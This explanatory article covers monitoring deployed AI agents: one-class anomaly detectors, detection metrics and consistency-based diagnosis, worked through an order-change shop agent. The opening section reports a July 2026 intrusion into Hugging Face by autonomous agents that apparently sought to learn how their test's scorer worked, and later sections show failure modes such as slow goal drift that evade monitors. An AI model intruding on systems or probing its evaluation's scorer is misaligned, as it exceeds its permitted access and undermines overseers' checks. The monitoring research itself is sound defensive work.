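# Monitoring deployed AI agents: detecting anomalies and diagnosing failures

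## Anomaly, failure and diagnosis: three different questions about a run

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line. Many organisations run agents without a person reviewing every task. They rely instead on a monitor, a program that receives measurements of what the agent does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Somebody then has to find out what went wrong. Detection and diagnosis need different information, and a tool that is good at detection may be of little use for diagnosis.

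An incident in July 2026 was detected, attributed and explained at different times. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describing an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company's anomaly-detection pipeline had flagged the intrusion, but the company did not yet know which model was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI determined that activity by its own agents was likely related to the intrusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how their test's scorer worked, more than to get its answer keys.

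### The record of a run

Monitoring starts from the agent's trajectory, or run, which is the recorded sequence of its steps on one task, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes a trajectory as σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where s₀ is the starting state of the system, each a is an action and each later s is the state after that action. It also defines a function f(σ), which is 1 if the run completes its task and 0 otherwise. Monitoring an agent while it is still running is harder because success depends on the whole trajectory. At step five of a twelve-step run, for example, the monitor can use only the first five actions.

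The monitor also doesn't receive a record of everything that happened. It receives a log written by software wrapped around the agent, and the designers of that software choose what the log includes. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and sorts the possible contents: the inputs and results of each operation, timestamps and token counts, any reasoning the agent writes out, the permissions under which it acts, and the identities and states of the agents involved. Some logs also link each operation to the one that started it. According to the survey, even detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence. A log with the time and status of every database query, but without the text returned, can show that the agent looked up a price but not whether it read the price correctly.

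The monitor uses the log to compute telemetry, the measurements it works with at each step. The simplest version tested in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) represents each step as a list of 43 numbers. Thirty-two encode the step's text, four summarise how uncertain the language model was about the tokens it produced, and the rest record the type of action, the latency, the length of the output and whether an error occurred. The first version left out the text that tools returned, so a corrupted tool result could not directly affect the text features; Dubey then added that text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) instead uses the language model's activations (its internal numerical state) just before it acts. Reading these requires running the model on one's own machines or having comparable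 access.

### Four terms

An **anomaly** is behaviour that is improbable under a model of normal behaviour. This nominal model may be a statistical summary of healthy runs or a written description of how the system should behave. The monitor scores how improbable the behaviour is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. An anomaly need not be harmful, and whether behaviour counts as one depends on the choice of nominal model. Dubey fitted a monitor to healthy runs of an agent built on one language model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to an agent built on another, Llama 3.1 8B, with a matched task and the same kind of tools. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of the healthy Llama runs because they differed from Qwen's.

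A **failure** is a run that does not achieve its task or that breaks a requirement, whether or not it looks unusual. In the notation above, a run that does not achieve its task has f(σ) = 0. Naagarajan and Streif used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer, and a run's success depends only on the final state of the database, not on the conversation. A silent failure is one that raises no error and ends in a normal-looking reply.

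Researchers do not all use the term "anomaly" in the same way. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) define an anomaly as any event before, during or after execution that disrupts the task or prevents its effective completion. This definition makes every failure an anomaly, which is reasonable for cataloguing things that go wrong but poor for judging monitors, because there we want to measure how many failures look unusual. Their survey includes an agent that works through an analysis with no visible abnormality but fails because it stops too early. Under the statistical definition, that run is a failure but may not be an anomaly.

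**Detection** is deciding whether something is wrong with a run, and sometimes when it went wrong. **Diagnosis** is deciding which part, step or cause explains the problem. A detector trained on healthy runs measures how unusual a run is, which is only evidence of failure, so it can flag a healthy run that looks unusual or miss a failed run that looks normal.

### An order-change agent

To distinguish these terms, suppose a shop uses an agent to change customers' orders. The agent has four parts. Lookup (L) fetches the order from the database, reading (X) picks the needed values from the result, total (T) multiplies price by quantity, and writing (D) stores the changed order. A customer has ordered two lamps at €40 each and now wants three. In a healthy run, L fetches the right record, X reads a price of €40, T computes €120, and D writes three lamps and €120 to the database.

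In a faulty run of the same task, the database ends with three lamps and a total of €150. No tool returns an error, every step takes about its usual time, and the agent tells the customer that the change is done.

Since a run can be anomalous or normal, and can fail or succeed, four combinations are possible. Each can occur in this shop.

| | The run fails | The run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Anomalous** | A loop of tool errors: the agent sends L a malformed order number, gets an error, and sends the same number again until its budget runs out. | An unusual but correct recovery: L times out, so the agent finds the order through the customer's email address and completes the change. |
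| **Normal** | A fluent early stop: the agent finds the order, thanks the customer, says a colleague will take over, and ends, although it could have made the change. | A routine success: the agent fetches, reads, computes and writes, and the stored total is €120. |

Monitors do best on loops of tool errors, whose repetition and error codes show up in almost any telemetry. In Dubey's study, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of looping runs, depending on the collection of real agent runs. For cascades of tool errors, it caught between 17% and 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine collections.

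An unusual recovery can trigger a false alarm, but it is hard to say how often this happens. Dubey found that a monitor calibrated on healthy runs under matching conditions still raised alarms on 36% of healthy episodes in one test. Dubey does not break those episodes down, and many may be ordinary variation rather than unusual recoveries. Either way, an operator who stopped every flagged run in that test would have stopped more than a third of the healthy ones.

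Failures in which the agent stops early are hard to detect. Naagarajan and Streif divide silent failures into harmful actions, where a step puts the goal out of reach, and omissions, where the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. In their main collection, replay (re-running the task from recorded points) confirmed that a step had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of the 596 failed runs. The rest were omissions. Their agent was weak, succeeding in 64 of 660 runs, and a stronger agent might fail in a different mix of ways. But the difficulty they describe is general. A successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as an omission, so the closing text does not distinguish the two.

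Using a language model as a judge does not remove the problem. The one that Naagarajan and Streif used labelled 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence in that verdict ranked the runs no better than chance. *CURA* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that operate computers, reports that an agent's own statement about whether it has completed the task is also a poor signal of failure. A much simpler check can catch some early stops. Dubey's statistical monitors missed seven runs that broke off silently, and checking whether the final step was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven. That check would, however, miss the polite early stop in the table.

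### What a diagnosis can name

Suppose someone has noticed the €150 total and wants to know what happened. "What went wrong?" has at least four kinds of answer.

A diagnosis may name a **step**, the point in the run where something went wrong. If the agent misread the price as €50, that is the step in which it read the lookup result. Authors call this the decisive step, but some define it as the step whose correction would make the run succeed, and others as the step that made the goal unreachable. An omission may have no such step, because the agent left work undone without doing anything wrong at any particular moment.

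A diagnosis may name an **agent**, which is informative only when several agents share a task. The shop has only one, so the answer is trivial. If a separate pricing agent had supplied the figures, tracing the error to it would tell the operator which agent's instructions to inspect. Naming the agent also appears to be easier than naming the step. Earlier work that Dubey cites identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in 14.2%.

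It may name a **component**, a part that does a certain kind of work (here L, X, T or D). Components and steps do not match one to one, because the same component can run at several steps. If the agent used X at steps 2, 6 and 9 of a longer run, "X misreads prices" would be a claim about all three steps, while "step 6 was wrong" would be a claim about one. The wrong total alone does not show which component is at fault. L may have fetched a record for a €50 lamp, X may have misread the price, T may have multiplied wrongly, or D may have stored a different number from the one it received. The older discipline of fault diagnosis narrows such lists by finding conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all be working correctly given what was observed. From these it derives minimal diagnoses, the smallest sets of faulty components that would remove every conflict.

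Finally, a diagnosis may name a **category of cause**. Wang, Pei and colleagues sort problems inside one agent into reasoning, action, memory and security, and problems between agents into task specification, orchestration (how the system divides up and plans the work), communication and termination. MAST, a catalogue that Dubey uses for comparison, has 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 annotated runs. Categories are useful for counting failures. A shop that finds "misread tool result" behind most of its bad orders knows what to fix first. But for a single bad order, the category doesn't identify which of the agent's many readings was wrong, and the operator needs to know that to undo the damage.

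These answers also require different evidence. To identify the step that caused a failure, an investigator needs an ordered record of the run and a way to test what would have happened if that step had been different. To identify the faulty component, the investigator needs to know what each component should produce from its inputs. A monitor trained only on healthy telemetry doesn't supply either kind of evidence by itself, even when its alarm is correct.

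### Measuring a detector

Four measures recur in the evidence on detection, and each treats a failed run as the thing to find.

- **Recall** is the share of failed runs on which the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that fall on failed runs.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of healthy runs on which the monitor raises an alarm.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so that 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking.

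Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse, and the distinction matters more as failures become rarer. In one of Dubey's comparisons, the monitor had a recall of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. If 500 of 1,000 runs fail, a monitor with those rates raises 270 correct alarms and 85 false ones, for a precision of 76%. If only 50 fail, the same monitor raises 27 correct alarms and about 160 false ones, and precision drops to 14%. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor of this kind should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

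AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, and it gives a rough idea of how far anomaly and failure overlap. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) scored the runs of coding agents for several kinds of anomaly, such as excessive cycles and unusual length, without using failure labels. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.747 on one set of runs and 0.653 on another. On the first set, a failed run scored as more anomalous than a successful one about three times in four.

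The figure also depends heavily on the telemetry. On the τ-bench runs, Naagarajan and Streif obtained 0.787 from the model's activations but only 0.551 from the text of the conversation, so a run with normal wording may still have an anomalous internal state. Activations were a weak signal for failures with no surface sign. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only runs without a tool error, from a partly different collection, the figure for activations fell to 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720).

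A monitor with a respectable AUROC can also miss nearly all failures, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a deployed monitor has to use one. Dubey applied the monitor to 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs from AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project. The AUROC was 0.745, but with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures, roughly what flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught.

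## How a detector learned from healthy runs raises an alarm

An operator starting to monitor an agent usually has many successful runs and few labelled failures. One-class learning builds a monitor from the successful runs alone. The operator fits a model to them, scores each step of a new run by how far it departs from the patterns the model learned, and sets the alarm threshold from the scores of other successful runs. Failures are used only to test the finished monitor.

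Detecting anomalies by learning from healthy data predates language-model agents. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) identifies the principles and unstated assumptions that anomaly detection methods share. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) groups the methods by what the model learns. A probabilistic model learns how likely each kind of healthy data is, and a one-class classifier learns a boundary around the healthy data. A reconstruction model learns to compress and reconstruct healthy data, so a large reconstruction error marks an anomaly. Because an agent's run is a sequence, a monitor can also predict each step from the earlier ones and use the prediction error as its anomaly score.

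The method needs no failure labels, but it still depends on some check of outcomes to establish that the training runs were healthy. Naagarajan and Streif call these runs trusted, meaning that they succeeded and that the deployment can recognise this from what happened afterwards, such as an order arriving as the customer wanted it.

An operator sets the threshold using healthy runs that were not used to fit the model. To accept false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, the operator might score 200 of them and set the threshold so that ten score above it. A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm in each run. If it flagged 5% of healthy steps, and the steps were independent, it would raise at least one alarm in 46% of healthy twelve-step runs. Dubey avoids this by setting the threshold from the highest score in each healthy run. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in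 *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, also fit a model only to successful runs, but they set their threshold from the scores of individual steps because they look for the faulty steps in a run that has already failed.

### From telemetry to an alarm

Dubey describes a monitor of this kind in enough detail to follow an agent's step from telemetry to alarm. The paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026. Most of its agents use small local models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so its detection rates may not hold for larger agents, but the mechanism does not depend on the agent's size.

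At step t the monitor receives the 43 telemetry numbers, grouped into three channels:

xₜ = [eₜ; uₜ; mₜ]

Here eₜ holds the text features, uₜ the uncertainty features and mₜ the action features. Dubey computes the text features without a language model, by hashing each sequence of three characters into a fixed-length vector. This is fast, but the features reflect spelling more than meaning. Two long replies that differ only in a price, €120 versus €150, get almost the same features.

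For each channel, the monitor keeps a numerical summary of the run so far, called the state, and updates it at every step:

hₜ = (1 − α) hₜ₋₁ + α tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + W_in xₜ)

The number α controls how quickly new steps displace old ones. W and W_in are matrices of random numbers that stay fixed, and a network built this way is called an echo-state network. The random weights encode nothing about agents. They mix past steps into many different combinations, and a simple linear model, the readout A, then learns which combinations help to predict the next step:

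x̂ₜ₊₁ = A [hₜ; xₜ; 1]

Dubey fits A to healthy runs by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression has an exact solution, so fitting takes 1.7 seconds. Training all the weights of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, takes 68 seconds.

When the next step arrives, the monitor compares it with the prediction. Raw residuals are hard to compare across features, because an error of 0.3 may be ordinary for latency and extraordinary for an error flag. The monitor therefore divides each residual by σⱼ, the usual size of that feature's residual on held-out healthy runs. The surprise of the step is

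qₜ = averageₖ maxⱼ ((x̂ₜⱼ − xₜⱼ) / σⱼ)²

where j runs over the features in the channel and k over several networks with different random weights. A residual three times its usual size gives a value of 9. Because the formula takes the largest value in the channel, one very odd feature counts in full even if all the others look normal.

### Adding up small surprises

An alarm on any single surprising step would miss failures in which every step is only slightly odd. Dubey uses CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for noticing small, lasting shifts in a measured quantity. The monitor keeps a running sum for each channel:

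Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + z(qₜ) − κ), with S₀ = 0

Here z(qₜ) is the surprise on a standard scale, where an ordinary healthy step is near zero. The monitor subtracts the allowance κ at every step so that ordinary variation does not build up.

Suppose the allowance is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5, and five steps have standardised surprises of 0.2, −0.5, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5.

| Step | z | z − 0.5 | Running sum S | Above 2.5? |
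|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | No |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 | No |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Yes |

The monitor raises an alarm at step five, although no single step exceeds 2.5. A rule that applied the same threshold to each step separately would not have raised one. If its threshold were lowered to 1.5, that rule would flag the run at step four, but it would also flag every healthy run with one step at 1.6.

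The floor at zero keeps a long healthy stretch from hiding a later failure. Without it, the first two steps would leave the sum at −1.3, and step five would bring it only to 1.7.

CUSUM adds up prediction errors, so it can detect a change only if the change produces them. Dubey introduces CUSUM to catch slow drift, but reports that slow goal drift, in which the agent gradually moves away from its task, evaded every tested monitor that relied on surprise at each step. This is likely because the network predicts each step from the recent ones. If the agent's behaviour changes slowly enough, its predictions change too, and the surprise stays below the allowance.

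The last stage combines the three channels. The monitor takes the largest of the three sums and compares it with a threshold θ:

sₜ = max(Sₜ for text, Sₜ for uncertainty, Sₜ for action)

θ = Q₁₋β {maxₜ sₜ over healthy validation runs}

Q₁₋β is the quantile that leaves a share β of the healthy runs above it, so β = 0.05 targets false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. Dubey keeps the channels separate because uncertainty supplies only four of the 43 numbers, and averaging all 43 would dilute a change in those four. However, removing the uncertainty channel from four collections of real agent runs changed the AUROC by 0.000, so an operator whose model provider withholds token probabilities loses almost nothing.

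Scoring takes about 200 microseconds per step, and computing the telemetry adds a median of 674 microseconds. The random network may not be the important part of the design, because in simulated data a trained GRU given the same running sums and channel maximum did better than the echo-state network. The abstract that Hugging Face lists for Dubey's paper says that the monitor detects 71% of failures at an AUROC of 0.872, and connects this result to 2,823 agent runs. In the paper itself, that result comes from the simulation, for which Dubey constructed the telemetry directly without running a language model.

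### Other ways to measure distance from normal

A cheaper monitor can ignore the order of steps. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a step lies from the average healthy step, taking into account how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

D(xₜ) = √((xₜ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xₜ − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the healthy steps and Σ is their covariance matrix. Ten seconds of latency gives a large distance if healthy steps take one or two seconds, and a small one if their latency varies widely. The distance doesn't depend on earlier steps, so the twentieth call to the order database counts as just as normal as the first. Dubey reports that this method takes about one-fiftieth as much computation as the echo-state network.

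Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, takes the opposite approach and compresses the whole run into one vector. The model has two parts. One turns the description of the task into a vector of 128 numbers. The other is a recurrent autoencoder, which reads the steps in order, compresses them into a second vector of 128 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original steps from it. Advani trains both parts together on 5,752 good runs with the loss

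L = L_contrastive + 0.5 L_reconstruction

The contrastive term pulls a task's vector towards the vector of its own run and away from those of other runs in the same training batch, so it penalises a sensible plan for the wrong task. The reconstruction term penalises errors in restoring the sequence, so a run whose steps do not fit together should score badly. On a validation set, the full model reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.92, against 0.82 with the contrastive term alone and 0.75 with the reconstruction term alone. Standard detectors that received only the average of a run's step vectors scored between 0.53 and 0.69 on the synthetic test runs. Advani's explanation is that averaging dilutes a few bad steps among many good ones.

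Advani's model is only partly a one-class detector. It trains on good runs, but Advani chose its threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set that included anomalies, which GPT-5 created by inserting one to three invalid steps into good runs. An operator with only healthy runs could not set the threshold this way. The model scored 0.88 to 0.94 on test anomalies created by the same procedure. Its recall was 0.86 and 0.92 on two outside collections of failures, but neither contained normal runs, so these results do not show how often it would raise false alarms there. F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, which Advani attributes to the fixed size of the vector that represents the whole run.

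### Distance in the agent's internal state

Naagarajan and Streif measure distance on the activations of the agent's language model. At each step they record the vector hₜ from the model's final layer, just before the agent starts to produce its action. From trusted runs they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of the vector's d coordinates. The score of a new step is

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖₂ / √d

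If every coordinate lies one standard deviation from its mean, zₜ is 1. The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance but ignores how coordinates vary together, so it needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate. A full covariance matrix would be hard to estimate with 4,096 coordinates and a few dozen trusted runs. A run's score is its largest zₜ, and the threshold is a quantile of the trusted runs' scores. When Naagarajan and Streif test a trusted run, they leave it out of the reference, because otherwise the run would be compared with a reference computed partly from itself.

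This distance produced their AUROC of 0.787 on the 660 τ-bench runs. On the same runs, counting the steps gave 0.716 and measuring the length of the transcript gave 0.640. Neither measure needs a model of normal behaviour, so a learned detector should beat both. Two detectors were based on earlier work. The one that looks for repeated actions reached 0.670, and the one that looks for unusual transitions between tools reached 0.619. The first can miss an agent that stops early without repeating anything.

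The advantage of activations over step count is less certain than their advantage over transcript length. In the planned significance tests, activations did better than transcript length and a text embedding (p < 0.001 for both). Those tests did not include step count, and its 95% confidence interval (0.652 to 0.777) overlaps with that for activations (0.708 to 0.857). Activations reached 0.794 on retail tasks, compared with 0.585 for step count, but only 0.783 on airline tasks, compared with 0.769. The run score is also partly a measure of length, because a longer run has more chances to contain one high-scoring step. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the statistical effect of transcript length, the figure for activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679.

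Combining steps by taking the maximum score was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 collections. On several sets of arithmetic problems, the mean of the three highest-scoring steps did better. Naagarajan and Streif attribute this to wrong answers mildly disturbing several steps, a pattern that CUSUM can detect by accumulating evidence. The maximum usually did better on the τ-bench runs, where a single step in which the agent gives up often stands out.

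Activations and text can reveal different failures. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items using a made-up order number, #W0000000. The call was well formed and the text looked ordinary, but the activation was far from normal. In an airline run, the agent's first and only action was to hand the customer to a human. The wording revealed the failure, while the activation changed little. Naagarajan and Streif also found that the text signal depended on which model played the customer. When they replaced GPT-4o with an open model in that role, the AUROC of the text embedding fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activations rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. A detector that relies on text can therefore perform well in a test because of the model playing the customer.

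### Which failures the telemetry monitor catches

In most of Dubey's tests, a program injects a failure into a live run at a known step, called the onset, for example by corrupting what a tool returns. This allows a direct comparison of failure types. The results below come from nine collections of real agent runs, though not every collection contains every type.

| Injected failure | What changes in the run | Share caught, by collection |
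|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent repeats its actions | 48% to 100% |
| Tool cascade | One tool error follows another | 17% to 100% |
| Goal drift | The agent turns to a different goal | 66% to 86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed result | A tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document | A tool returns an off-topic document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detects failures well when they change what the agent does, but poorly when they change only the content the agent works with. Dubey added nine features to address this, including how closely a tool result resembles the query and whether structured data are well formed. The best way of using them raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58% over 313 runs, and of behavioural failures from 74% to 79% over 561 runs. The features made no difference on frameworks where the corruption left the text of the result unchanged.

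They also cannot help when the content is wrong but plausible. If the shop's database returns €50 for a lamp that costs €40, the telemetry looks normal because the result has the right format, arrives at the usual speed and answers the query. Dubey concludes that finding such an error requires an outside reference. For some related errors, such as a total that does not follow from the prices the agent received, Dubey uses deterministic checks instead of a learned monitor.

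Even a failure that changes behaviour may end before enough evidence has built up. Across 1,002 runs with injected failures, Dubey found that the echo-state monitor's lead over the Mahalanobis distance grew with the number of steps after onset. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher with three steps or fewer, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more. Both methods caught 372 of the failures, only the echo-state monitor caught another 273, only the Mahalanobis distance caught another 57, and neither caught the remaining 300. On two collections of short runs, a variant of the memoryless Mahalanobis distance ranked runs better than the echo-state monitor, with AUROCs of 0.848 against 0.777 and 0.665 against 0.556.

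The same effect accounts for a gap in detection rates between agents using different models. On a long research task, the monitor caught 57% of failures by an agent using Qwen and 38% of failures by one using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini failures had a median of four steps after the onset, compared with eight for Qwen. Among failures with a similar number of steps after the onset, the rates were almost equal, at 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen.

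It also helps explain why the monitor ranked runs fairly well on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another project's agents, but caught hardly any failures at its alarm threshold. In 61% of the failures, the run ends within three steps of the onset, and the monitor caught none of these. Only 53 of the 771 failures continue for at least nine steps after the onset, and the monitor caught 51% of those, compared with 17% for the Mahalanobis distance. The ranking could still be fairly good because a failed run can score above a typical healthy run but below the most unusual healthy runs, which determine the threshold.

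The monitor did better on ATBench, a second outside collection that labels runs as safe or unsafe. Its AUROC was 0.779, and it caught 31% of unsafe runs. It caught 51% of the runs in which the agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those involving inaccurate information. So the monitor catches problems in behaviour more often than problems in content even in runs that Dubey did not produce or label.

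### From injected to natural failures

Injecting failures makes a test easier to interpret, but it may also make the failures easier to detect, because the injecting program causes a distinct change at a particular step. Dubey therefore collected 30 runs without injection, sampling the agent's outputs at a high temperature (a setting that makes them more random). Eleven of them failed. The agent broke off silently in seven, made up a count in three, and blended in retrieved material without proper support in one.

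Monitors that kept their earlier calibration caught one of the three made-up counts. Across all the natural failures, their AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing, so the failed runs tended to look more normal than the successful ones. Early stops may explain part of this, since a run that ends early has fewer steps to accumulate surprise. In one run with a made-up count that Dubey plots, the running sum stays flat throughout because inventing the number did not disturb the agent's pattern of actions.

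Eleven failures are too few for a reliable detection rate, and Dubey does not claim one. A follow-up with a design fixed in advance needed at least ten made-up results, but the agents produced only two in 55 more runs. The evidence that the monitor works therefore comes mainly from injected failures. Evidence on natural failures matters most to an operator, and the little that exists is discouraging.

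### When the agent changes

A model of healthy runs describes one agent in one setting. When Dubey moved the monitor from the Qwen agent to the matched Llama agent, it raised false alarms on most healthy runs and ranked runs little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.527. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the Llama failures were evidently detectable, and the problem was that the old model of normal behaviour no longer applied. Moving the monitor from the 7B Qwen model to the 3B one also reduced it to chance, but this is weaker evidence, because recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556 and the smaller model's failures may be hard to detect.

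These results are hard to reconcile with those on AFTraj-2K and ATBench, where Dubey reports that the ranking carried over without retraining. It is odd that a monitor should keep working after a change of project, agents and tasks but not after a change of language model alone, and Dubey does not explain the discrepancy. In line with the more cautious finding, the paper recommends collecting healthy runs under the exact conditions of use, including the temperature, the set of tools and the usual latency, and refitting the monitor when these change.

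A monitor that uses activations is tied even more closely to the model. The two models in Dubey's transfer test have internal vectors of different lengths (3,584 for Qwen2.5 7B and 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B), so a reference for one cannot score the other. Smaller changes have less effect. When Naagarajan and Streif kept the same model but raised its temperature to 0.7, the old reference gave an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.814 for a new one.

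Recalibration needs few runs if they are the right ones. In an earlier collection of 165 runs, Naagarajan and Streif reduced the number of trusted runs from 21 to 5, and the AUROC for activations stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. They also mixed failed runs into the trusted set, as an operator might do by accident when failures are silent. When failures made up 30% of the set, the AUROC hardly changed for activations (from 0.842 to 0.849) but fell from 0.857 to 0.753 for the text embedding. The activation method averages over steps, and most steps of an early-stopping run are normal, so these runs hardly change the average. The text method uses one vector for each run, so the wording of a failed ending directly affects its baseline for normal runs.

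Failure labels would have added little in this collection. Combining the signals with weights fitted to labelled failures gave an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.859 for equal weights. But with only 21 successful runs, a supervised method had little to learn from, and the result might change with more data.

It is harder to train a detector for an agent that rarely succeeds, because there are few healthy runs to learn from. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests on the airline tasks, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded in three of the first 50 runs and three of the next 55. They estimated that collecting 64 trusted runs, as in their main test, would take about a thousand runs, and they did not try to fit a detector for that agent.

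## Diagnosis from a model of the parts

A detector that learns from healthy runs gives an operator a score, but repairing a system requires knowing which part to fix. Two papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* showed how to identify the faulty part from a description of how each part should behave. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave the logical theory, and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a program that located faults in digital circuits and chose which measurement to take next. The approach is called consistency-based diagnosis because it looks for the parts whose failure would make the description consistent with the observations.

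### Describing the parts

Reiter's theory takes three inputs. The system description (SD) is a set of logical rules for how the parts behave and how they connect. COMPONENTS is the list of parts that might be faulty, and OBS is the set of observations. A rule about a part's behaviour applies only if that part is not abnormal, which Reiter writes as ¬AB(c) for a component c. In the order-change agent, the rule for the total component T is

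¬AB(T) → total = price × quantity

If T is abnormal, this rule predicts nothing about the total.

The shop's stored order contains a unit price as well as a total. The writing component D receives the unit price directly from the reading component X.

| Component | Behaviour when it is not abnormal |
|---|---|
| L (lookup) | The lookup result shows the lamp's price as it stands in the database |
| X (reading) | The price passed on is the price in the lookup result |
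| T (total) | The total is the price from X times the quantity |
| D (writing) | The stored order contains the unit price from X and the total from T |

In the faulty run, the stored total is €150, but the rules predict €120 if all four components are normal. Given the description and the observations, the assumptions ¬AB(L), ¬AB(X), ¬AB(T) and ¬AB(D) therefore cannot all be true, and the investigator has to withdraw at least one.

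Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ COMPONENTS, c ∉ Δ}

is consistent. "Minimal" means that no smaller set inside Δ would also restore consistency. Without this condition, an investigator could usually explain a contradiction by declaring every component faulty.

### From conflicts to diagnoses

Four components have only 16 possible sets of faults, but 20 components have more than a million, so testing every set soon becomes impractical. Both papers start instead from conflicts, the sets of components that cannot all be working correctly.

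If the investigator knows only the stored total, there is one conflict, {L, X, T, D}. Suppose the log also shows that T produced €150. The predicted output was €120, and this prediction relies on L, X and T but not on D, which gives the smaller conflict {L, X, T}. The stored unit price is also wrong: it is €50, not the predicted €40. That prediction relies on L, X and D, so {L, X, D} is a second conflict.

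A diagnosis has to include at least one member of every conflict, since otherwise some conflict would remain. A set with this property is called a hitting set, and Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. L and X each belong to both conflicts, so {L} and {X} are diagnoses. T and D each belong to only one, so they form a diagnosis only together, as {T, D}. {L, T} also hits both conflicts, but it isn't minimal, because L alone is enough.

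Under {L} or {X}, T received a price of €50 and multiplied it correctly, so T is not at fault for the wrong total. Under {T, D}, X passed on the correct price, T multiplied it wrongly, and D separately stored the wrong unit price.

Reiter finds the hitting sets with a search tree. The search starts from one conflict, here {L, X, T}, and tests each member in turn as the faulty part. If L is faulty, a theorem prover finds no contradiction among the assumptions about X, T and D, so {L} is a diagnosis. {X} is a diagnosis for the same reason. If T is faulty, the assumptions about L, X and D still contradict the stored unit price, which yields the conflict {L, X, D}. The search then adds each member of that conflict to T. It drops {T, L} and {T, X} because they contain the diagnoses {L} and {X}, and it keeps {T, D}. The search reaches small diagnoses first and computes conflicts only when it needs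 them. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that Reiter's published algorithm can miss diagnoses, and they published a corrected version.

Even a correct output can produce a conflict. De Kleer and Williams use a circuit in which multipliers M1, M2 and M3 should each produce 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both sums should be 12. A1 outputs 10 and A2 outputs 12. If A1 and M1 are working, M2 must have produced 4. If A2 and M3 are also working, A2 should have output 10, but it output 12. So A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working, and they form a conflict. An investigator diagnosing an agent's failure should therefore also record the parts of the result that were correct.

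### Choosing what to look at next

The order-change agent still has three diagnoses. To compare them, de Kleer and Williams assign each component a prior fault probability and assume that components fail independently. The probability of a diagnosis is then the product of the fault probabilities of its components and the probabilities that all the others are healthy. If each component has a fault probability of 0.02, the relative weights of {L}, {X} and {T, D} are 49, 49 and 1.

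The next observation should reduce the uncertainty among them as much as possible. De Kleer and Williams measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when all diagnoses are equally likely and zero when only one remains. They show that the expected entropy after observing a quantity x is

Hₑ(x) = H + Σₖ p(x = vₖ) log p(x = vₖ) + p(U) log m

Here the vₖ are the m values that x could take, and U is the set of diagnoses that predict no value for x. The investigator chooses the x with the lowest Hₑ. When every diagnosis predicts a value, the last term is zero, and the best observation splits the probability most evenly.

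In the example, the investigator could check the price in the lookup result or the price that X passed on. The entropy of the three diagnoses is 1.07 bits.

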